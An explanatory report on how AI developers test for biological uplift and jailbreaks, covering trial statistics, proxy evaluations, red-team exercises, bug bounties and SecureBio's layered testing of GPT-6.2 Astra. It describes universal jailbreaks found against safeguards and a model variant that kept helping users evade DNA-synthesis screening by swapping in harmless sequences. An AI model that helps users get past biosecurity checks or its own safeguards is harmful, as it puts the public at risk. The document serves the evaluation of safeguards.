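# How Frontier AI Developers Test for Biological Uplift and Jailbreaks

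## What uplift trials and jailbreak tests measure

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, general-purpose AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. A model that helps a student plan a cell-culture experiment might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore needs to find out whether it could materially help a person cause biological harm and, if so, whether the safeguards around it stop that help from reaching the person.

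Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that measure what a model can help people do. Jailbreak tests measure how well a model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help the safeguards should block. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, puts evidence about what a model can do in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers how harm could come about in a particular deployment, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. An internal committee weighs both reports before it recommends a release. OpenAI later publishes a version of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

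Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task with an AI model, compared with using ordinary tools such as web search. A model that reproduces a textbook page provides almost no uplift if a search engine finds the same page in a minute. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as a marginal advantage over the documents, search engines and software that people already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that others use the word differently. Researchers at RAND apply it to any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next.

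### How a trial works

Uplift trials usually recruit novices, people without training in the relevant biology, but studies define novices differently. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a major or minor in the subject. More than 2,000 people registered and 527 took part. Developers tend to choose participants who are easier to recruit. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warn that a company's own employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security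 clearances may know too much about the subject.

The researchers then randomly assign participants to work with the model or, in a control group, without it. This spreads talent and motivation across both groups, so a large enough difference in their final results suggests that the model caused it.

Both arms normally have internet access. Keeping AI out of the control arm is hard because search engines now show AI-written answers and participants can open a chatbot at home. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. If control participants do get help from AI, the measured uplift tends to shrink. Training only the model arm to use AI can inflate the measured uplift, because the lessons may also teach some biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving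 both arms the training.

An uplift trial's result also depends on which version of the model participants receive. If the model refuses half their questions, a low score could result from the model's limited knowledge or from its safeguards. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company gave participants in its weapons-planning trials a version of Claude with safeguards removed, to gauge the most the technology could do.

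Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they always use a substitute task. In some trials, participants write a plan. In others, they work with real biological materials in a wet lab, carrying out harmless procedures that require similar skills. Several of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered written exercises a highly dubious substitute for a real attack. Lab trials have limits too, because harmless agents may behave differently from dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials leave out access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge (the skills and received wisdom that protocols don't spell out).

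Scoring comes last and should be blind, meaning that the graders do not know which arm produced the work. In the Amazon study, at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and an additional expert stepped in when their ratings differed too much. The researchers then compare the arms' scores.

### Reading the result

Take a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm. Ten succeed at the task without the model and 18 succeed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio as the main measure:

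U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it = 0.18 ÷ 0.10 = 1.8

The difference is 8 percentage points. Whether that difference reflects the model or the luck of the draw depends on the numbers of people. Writing p₁ and p₀ for the success rates with and without the model, and n₁ and n₀ for the sizes of the two arms, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

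Here the square root is about 0.049, so the interval is 0.08 ± 0.096, or roughly −2 to +18 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the trial cannot rule out that the model made no difference.

The trial also cannot rule out a large uplift. The matching interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.9 to 3.7, so the data are compatible with a model that more than triples a novice's chances. Summarizing the result as "no significant uplift" would be technically right but quite misleading. With 400 people per arm and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to about +3 to +13 points and exclude zero. A trial needs nearly 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 18%, and few developers run trials that large. A hard task makes uplift even more difficult to detect, because there is little to compare when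 hardly anyone in either arm succeeds, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for results of this kind. Researchers state in advance how much uplift would worry them, then check whether the data rule out an effect that big. The paper gives a fivefold increase as an example. The hypothetical trial would pass at that limit, since 3.7 is below 5, but would fail if the limit were a doubling. A claim of safety therefore depends partly on the limit researchers choose, which they have to defend before the data come in.

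The ratio can mislead when few people succeed. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability, which is sensible when many people succeed with the model but much less so when only one does. A rise from one success in 100 to three in 100 gives a ratio of 3, although only two more people succeeded, so readers need the raw counts as well.

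Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want large samples and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if a measure rises by at least 10% of its scale and the rise is significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction, which gets stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The rise must also appear both when people plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. An 8-point gain like the hypothetical one would fail on both size and significance. Such a demanding rule makes a positive finding credible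 but can miss real uplift, so a negative finding is less reassuring.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) propose dropping hypothesis testing from uplift studies. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, they concluded that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. Such descriptions are valuable, especially from small studies, but developers do make go/no-go decisions whenever they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release.

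### Proxy evaluations and expert red-teaming

Trials are slow, so most of the evidence in system cards comes from proxy evaluations, which test the model alone, for example with sets of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A developer can run these on every new version. OpenAI uses them as the routine stage of its testing and sets in advance the score at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. A later stage, which the company calls "deep dives", includes wet-lab studies, consultations and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help. In 2024, OpenAI published the first trial by a developer, but it has since relied on other tests.

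Proxy evaluations measure a model's knowledge, and red-teaming can prove that the model can produce a dangerous answer. Neither shows what a novice would do with the answer or whether the novice could have managed without it. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize red-team exercises for ending once harmful content appears and for rarely including a comparison with conventional tools. In the biology part of the Amazon study, for example, experts rated 19% of the model-assisted work as expert-level or better, well above the study's 10% mark, yet Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift compared with the internet in that domain.

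Proxies can still give useful warning. A model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a virology lab, so a low score can be some evidence that the model offers little uplift, provided the testers drew out its full ability. High scores are harder to interpret, because only an experiment with people shows how much of the model's knowledge a novice can use. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and using trials only for spot checks. Fitting such a prediction would require results from many comparable trials, which do not yet exist.

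### What a jailbreak test reports

A jailbreak test normally runs with the safeguards turned back on. Testers take a set of prohibited questions and try to get the model to answer them. The defences may include the model's own refusal training, a safeguard classifier (a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content), or several defences at once. An Anthropic policy page (2026) describes four layers the company planned in October 2024: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of outputs, and a process for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the full set of layers, so a test result means little without knowing which layers were on.

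The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the prohibited help. Results with the same rate can differ greatly in severity. Suppose testers try 50 methods on each of 20 prohibited questions, for 1,000 attempts. The rate is 2% if one method works on all 20 questions and the rest fail, and also 2% if 20 methods each work on a single question. The first result is far worse because that method is a universal jailbreak, one that works across many or all prohibited questions in a domain, and an attacker who has it can get help with a whole project. The rate also depends on the graders' standard. Some graders count any answer that is not a refusal, while others require one that is accurate and detailed enough to be useful.

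Jailbreak tests can also measure effort, meaning the hours, attempts or dollars it took to get the first success. A safeguard that falls in ten minutes and one that falls after weeks of specialist work have both failed in a sense, but the second still stops people who lack the time or expertise to break it. Another measure is the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to biologists, so a low attack success rate should be reported with the false-refusal rate.

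The more thoroughly testers search for jailbreaks without finding any, the stronger the evidence that the model resists them. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. This calculation understates the risk, since real attackers learn from their failures, share what works and have months after release to keep trying. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, extends the search, but the strength of the evidence still depends on how much searching was done. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active during capability tests, whether testers tried to get around them, and how hard they tried, for instance how much time they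 spent looking for jailbreaks. Readers need that last item to judge how much a report of no jailbreaks means.

### How capability thresholds connect the two

Safety frameworks are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They connect the two kinds of test through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating known biological or chemical threats. It then needs strong safeguards before release, and in defending those safeguards the company can cite resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of users and restricted access. The Critical threshold covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards during development as well. Similarly, the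 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below a threshold, or one that had crossed it with the required safeguards in place.

An uplift trial helps determine how strong the evidence from jailbreak tests must be. If a helpful-only model gives novices no real advantage, jailbreaking the released model would help them little. If uplift is large or uncertain, the case for release relies on the safeguards. For example, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic technical background, although it had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires those protections.

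These policies are still changing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, according to its policy page, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that May. The same month, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting a rewrite. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold, which was in cybersecurity and triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

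The wording of the biology thresholds is loose at exactly the point a trial would need it to be tight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body, found broad agreement that the danger line lies where a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise. It also found that the frameworks qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave developers to judge what those words require. These are the thresholds for less skilled actors as they stood in May 2025:

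| Developer | Help that counts | Person helped | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Non-expert in the subject | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | Low-resourced actor | No baseline in the threshold |
| Meta | Enough capability to succeed at complex workflows | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Currently available research or tools |
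| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Low-skilled actor | No baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

None of these entries contains a number, so one company could treat a ratio of 1.8 as significant and another could treat it as negligible, and both could truthfully say they had followed their policy. The rule in the Amazon study is one attempt to quantify "material", but its 10% figure is a convention and isn't based on a calculation of how much extra risk a 10% better plan creates.

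The baselines in the last column also cause problems. If developers compare each new model with whatever tools exist at the time, each release can appear to add little uplift even as the total grows, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 avoids this, but the forum doubts that a fixed year will stay workable as the surrounding risks change. A fixed baseline is also hard to test against, because a control arm recruited today cannot use the internet of 2021. Researchers can only approximate it by blocking the parts that AI has since changed.

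## OpenAI's 2024 trial and the tests that replaced it

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which people answered questions about making biological threats, some with GPT-4 and some without. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model began to give people more dangerous information than they could already find online. OpenAI's biology testing now consists mostly of question sets, outside assessments and attempts to break its own safeguards.

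### The GPT-4 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 experts who had PhDs and professional wet-lab experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, the company randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants in the internet-only arm could be disqualified for using any generative AI tool, including the AI answers built into search engines.

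Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant did all five, in random order. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants worked under supervision in sessions of up to five hours. A task took 20 to 30 minutes on average, and all but two people finished.

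OpenAI measured five outcomes. Graders scored accuracy (whether an answer had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it found a novel approach), each from 1 to 10. The company also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they had found each task. On the accuracy scale, someone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because a real attempt would have stopped there. The main grader, a virologist with over a decade of experience in threat assessment, did not know which answers came from people with access to the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

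With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, though OpenAI cautioned that language models write long answers and that people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low with or without GPT-4. The model did not save time or clearly change how difficult people found the tasks.

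None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for each outcome, task and group with a Bonferroni correction, and a rank-based test gave the same result. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the threshold it had set for concern. More people reached that threshold with the model on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either under an exact test for small counts.

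That negative result depends heavily on the correction for multiple comparisons. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Correcting for all 50 combinations of outcome, task and group would raise that to about 1.1 standard deviations. The study could then reliably detect an effect only if the average person with the model outscored at least roughly 86% of the people without it.

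The two accuracy gains don't show whether experts benefit more than students, because the two groups used different models. Experts had a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. By one count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. The students were also more educated and experienced than the company had expected, with a median age of 25. Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or run code, and some participants given access to GPT-4 never used it, so the gains may understate what a determined user could have got from the same model.

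OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It thought the research-only version might help experts find information about biological threats but was unsure whether gains of that size mattered. Participants found dangerous material online more easily than the company expected, which suggested that laboratory access and expertise were bigger obstacles than information. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, the company worried more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, so it objected to relying on statistical significance alone.

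The study was expensive. OpenAI had to pay participants, build software and arrange security, which included running criminal background checks and confiscating the experts' phones. Each repetition would also expose new people to information about biological threats. OpenAI still planned to repeat the evaluation and to use these results to decide how many participants the next version would need.

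### The 2025 novice quizzes

The nearest thing to a successor appeared in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI first tested its method on experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background. It then recruited contractors from scientific and technical fields other than biology to play malicious novices. After at least a day to get used to the tool, each person took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They took one quiz with search engines but no language model and a second with ChatGPT agent.

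On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the gain was bigger than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and OpenAI concluded that the model had no large effect on people's ability to answer the questions.

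These p-values are more informative than most high p-values, which normally show only that a test failed to find an effect. Testing instead whether the gain was smaller than 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the anthrax quiz, which is good evidence against a large effect, and about 0.05 for the abrin quiz, which is borderline evidence. This comes close to the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. A moderate effect is still possible. If the two abrin groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points.

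The design was weaker than the GPT-4 trial's in other ways. OpenAI did not describe any random assignment, and if everyone took the unaided quiz first, practice or fatigue could have changed the second score. Participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so refusals could have lowered their scores. That was reasonable for a test of safeguards, which is how OpenAI classified the exercise. The company later cited the result as evidence that novices could not piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking questions. But the quizzes provide little evidence of how much the model would help someone who had already got past the safeguards.

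OpenAI relied on expert opinion to assess the unprotected model. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and rated how much it could help different kinds of user. They expected large gains for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months. No one tested whether these informed forecasts of uplift were accurate.

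The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring report in which outside experts grade developers' safety practices, found no mention of a randomized uplift trial since the release of GPT-5's system card in August 2025. The biological capability assessment in that card didn't include one either. OpenAI relied on five question sets and on outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Outsiders have also run their own comparisons with OpenAI's models. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, gave some volunteers the company's o1 model for a laboratory procedure, but it was too small to produce significant results.

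### Question sets and the "High" rating

ChatGPT agent was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for that rating. But earlier models had come close, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single one looking important. A month later it gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence, mainly to be ready for more capable updates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the ChatGPT agent decision as a precaution for other developers to copy.

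By April 2026 the rating had become routine. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company continued to treat its new model as High and supported the decision with proxy evaluations. Six of them had these results:

| Test | Task | Baseline or limit | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions | Median expert, 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on faulty published protocols | Expert consensus, 54% | Below |
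| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | Expert consensus, 80% | Below when refusals are excluded |
| Biochemistry | General questions on molecules and reactions | 30% jump over GPT-5.4 | Rise of 1.35 points |
| Protein binding | Pick the one working protein out of five | 50% correct | Minimal ability |
| DNA design | Beat a free design program | 80% of contests won | Well below |

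A seventh test, TroubleshootingBench, uses 52 laboratory protocols that scientists wrote from their own experience and that are not available online. Each protocol has three questions about a realistic mistake. Twelve PhD-level experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold.

How good a score looks can depend on the baseline. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model given more computing power to answer, scored 81.67%. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI had also given a lower baseline, the 63% scored by the PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, and every model it tested had already passed that. A model can therefore fall "below the expert baseline" and still score higher than most of the experts who took the test. Baselines also change when tests change.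 The human baseline for virology troubleshooting fell from 40% in the ChatGPT agent card to 22.1% in the GPT-5 card after SecureBio made the questions harder by letting them have several correct answers.

The protein and DNA tests address a different danger from the troubleshooting questions: the creation of new threats, which the Critical threshold covers. Designing a new biological agent could require knowing how a change in sequence alters what a molecule does. In the protein test, the five candidates have very similar sequences and all look promising to existing prediction software, so the model needs some judgement beyond what the software provides. OpenAI set the limit at 50% because laboratory projects have many steps and errors compound. If each of ten steps works half the time, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, whereas at 90% per step it succeeds about a third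 of the time. OpenAI presents this reasoning as a hypothesis, and the 50% figure is a judgement.

The Future of Life Institute described GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical because its results were above expert baselines on some knowledge tests but below the preset limits on the tests most relevant to Critical. OpenAI's own system card rates the model High for biology but explicitly rules out Critical only for cybersecurity. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology-focused model trained from GPT-5.5, OpenAI did state that the results met the High threshold and fell below Critical.

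The low design scores are fairly persuasive evidence that GPT-5.5 could not do those particular tasks, although OpenAI treats all its capability results as lower bounds that better prompting or longer runs might exceed. The proxies provide much weaker evidence about the High threshold, which depends on what a novice could do with the model's knowledge. Because its rating is precautionary, OpenAI can apply strong safeguards without first settling that question, but the size of the uplift remains unknown.

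Outside assessors also tested GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filters off. OpenAI reported that the later version beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. On one of the longer tasks, frequent refusals made the model's ability hard to judge, much as they had for the students in 2024. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a version that refused less often and tested whether it could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

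### GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so its finding about missing trials does not cover the models that OpenAI released in the second half of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the smallest and cheapest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the largest model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

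GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in the autumn. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newer model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialized biology. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability between the two models.

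For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added several tests that measure whether a model can do research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. A third test, by the firm Sequitur Research, requires the model to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human help. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying.

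OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas with a "railfree" model, one without biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, they found that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Two people are a very small sample, and the exercise had no control arm.

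None of the tests Turner describes compares people who have the model with people who don't. Most concern scientific creativity and autonomy, which matter more for the Critical threshold than for the High one. That focus would be sensible for a company that already applies High safeguards to every new flagship model, but it moves the testing further from the 2024 trial's question about ordinary users.

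### Testing the safeguards

As OpenAI came to treat its models as High, the case for releasing them depended more on whether people could bypass the safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, the company trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to keep answers on risky dual-use topics general. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower model reviewed them and blocked dangerous content. Human reviewers and automated checks could also ban accounts.

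OpenAI tested these layers separately. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reviewing model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently, only about 2% of the difficult prompts would get a dangerous answer through all of them. This estimate is optimistic because the test sets differed and attackers look for prompts on which every layer fails at once. The system also created problems for legitimate users, since about one in three of the items that the reviewing model flagged in the hard set was actually allowed.

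Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs then attacked the whole ChatGPT agent system. They sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these before release or decided on review that the content was permissible. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, also spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, which defeated some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but it also found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

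The most productive attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI gave the institute and CAISI early access to prototype safeguards and biological questions to try. The UK team also saw the monitoring models' private reasoning and the text of the company's policy, which ordinary attackers can't see. Over four rounds, with fixes after each, the team found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. Inside information probably made the attacks easier to find, so the count doesn't measure how exposed the product was to outsiders. It does show that a well-informed team can still find serious vulnerabilities after several other rounds of testing.

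OpenAI published less detail about its tests of GPT-5.5. It reported that experts who kept trying could get the model itself to produce prohibited biological help. A safety classifier then identified the important jailbreaks, and the final version of the safeguards blocked every serious one that the testers had found and verified. OpenAI did not report the number of testers, attempts or hours, which McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to supply. Blocking known attacks is also easier than blocking new ones. For this model, the UK institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards instead and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

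### Bounties and their terms

Since 2025 the company has also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology. For the ChatGPT agent bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, and testing began that September.

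OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes a narrower bounty. People could apply from 23 April to 22 June 2026, and OpenAI chose whom to admit. Participants could attack the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding product. To win $25,000, a participant had to be the first to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI could also choose to award smaller prizes for partial success. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

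On 9 July, before testing on GPT-5.5 had finished, OpenAI announced in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that it was making the scheme a continuing private programme and doubling the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July, and only to GPT-5.6 after that. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won, how many people had taken part or how long they had tried.

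A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, so the company has good reason to keep the prompts secret. It has less reason to withhold the number of participants, the hours they worked and the number of questions they got the model to answer, since these totals would not help an attacker. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the bounty went unclaimed after thousands of hours or somebody won it on the first afternoon. The scheme may well improve the safeguards, since the company learns of weaknesses it can repair, but it gives the public very little evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

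### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio works under more open terms. In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, it accepted suggestions from OpenAI on how to draw out the model's full ability but kept control of its methods, and it published both a summary and a technical report. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

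The assessors tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards, not only the product that customers would use. These included one without guardrails, one with the biology classifiers turned off, and some with every safeguard on. This let the assessors see what each layer contributed.

One of their benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on it, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra variant, so the ability was clearly there for safeguards to contain. The refusal rates were very different from one variant to the next:

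| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own safeguards | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early variant | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production variants | On | On | 100% |

The early GPT-6.2 variant refused almost no requests on this benchmark, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them even with their classifiers off. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio considered this partial protection at best, because a user could apply the same approach to a harmful sequence. After the interim report, OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused every request.

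Tests of the production variants alone would have shown a perfect score throughout, because the classifiers blocked every request even though the model behind them had largely stopped refusing. Tests of the railfree variant would also have missed the problem, since that variant has no safeguards to fail. Testing a version with one layer removed showed that the product depended on a single layer of defence for this kind of request, the same weakness FAR.AI had warned about in ChatGPT agent.

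The weakness would have mattered in practice because a jailbreak that fooled the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model. SecureBio also points out that a developer may turn classifiers off for customers with trusted access, such as vetted biologists, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main barrier. OpenAI fixed the problem within about a week of hearing about it, which was possible because the assessors reported it early and had time to test again before release.

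The refusal rates do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, because they come from a fixed set of requests and a determined attacker would keep changing the wording. The updated variant also scored perfectly on the same benchmark that had exposed the fault. OpenAI might have restored the model's general reluctance to help with evasion, or it might have corrected its behaviour only on requests much like those in the test. A second set of requests that the company had not seen before the fix would help show which it did.

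## Anthropic's uplift trials and the testing of its classifiers

Anthropic kept running uplift trials after OpenAI had switched to other tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and had an entry only for Anthropic, though the index's assessment later changed. Anthropic's early trials tested whether Claude, its family of models, could help novices plan an attack, and later trials tested the same for people with doctorates.

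The table lists the trials by release. The uplift figures are ratios of average scores. A critical failure is a single mistake that would probably make a laboratory protocol unworkable.

| Model | Participants | Task | Control | Result | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Contractors in groups of 8–10 | Plan for acquiring a bioweapon, up to 2 days | Internet only | Opus 4: 2.53×; Sonnet 4: 1.70× | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 only |
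| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | PhD-level experts | Protocol for a challenging virus, 4 days | Internet only | 1.97×; 5.8 critical failures out of 18 | Just short of one alarm level and clear of the other |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 20 molecular biology PhDs | Novel biological workflows, up to 20 hours | Internet only | About 2× | Evidence against needing the next level of safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | PhD-level experts | Protocol for a challenging virus, 3 days | Control group | 6.6 critical failures | Same |
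| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Experts | Protocol for a challenging virus | Internet only | 4.3 critical failures, against 11.6 | Evidence of help with known weapons |
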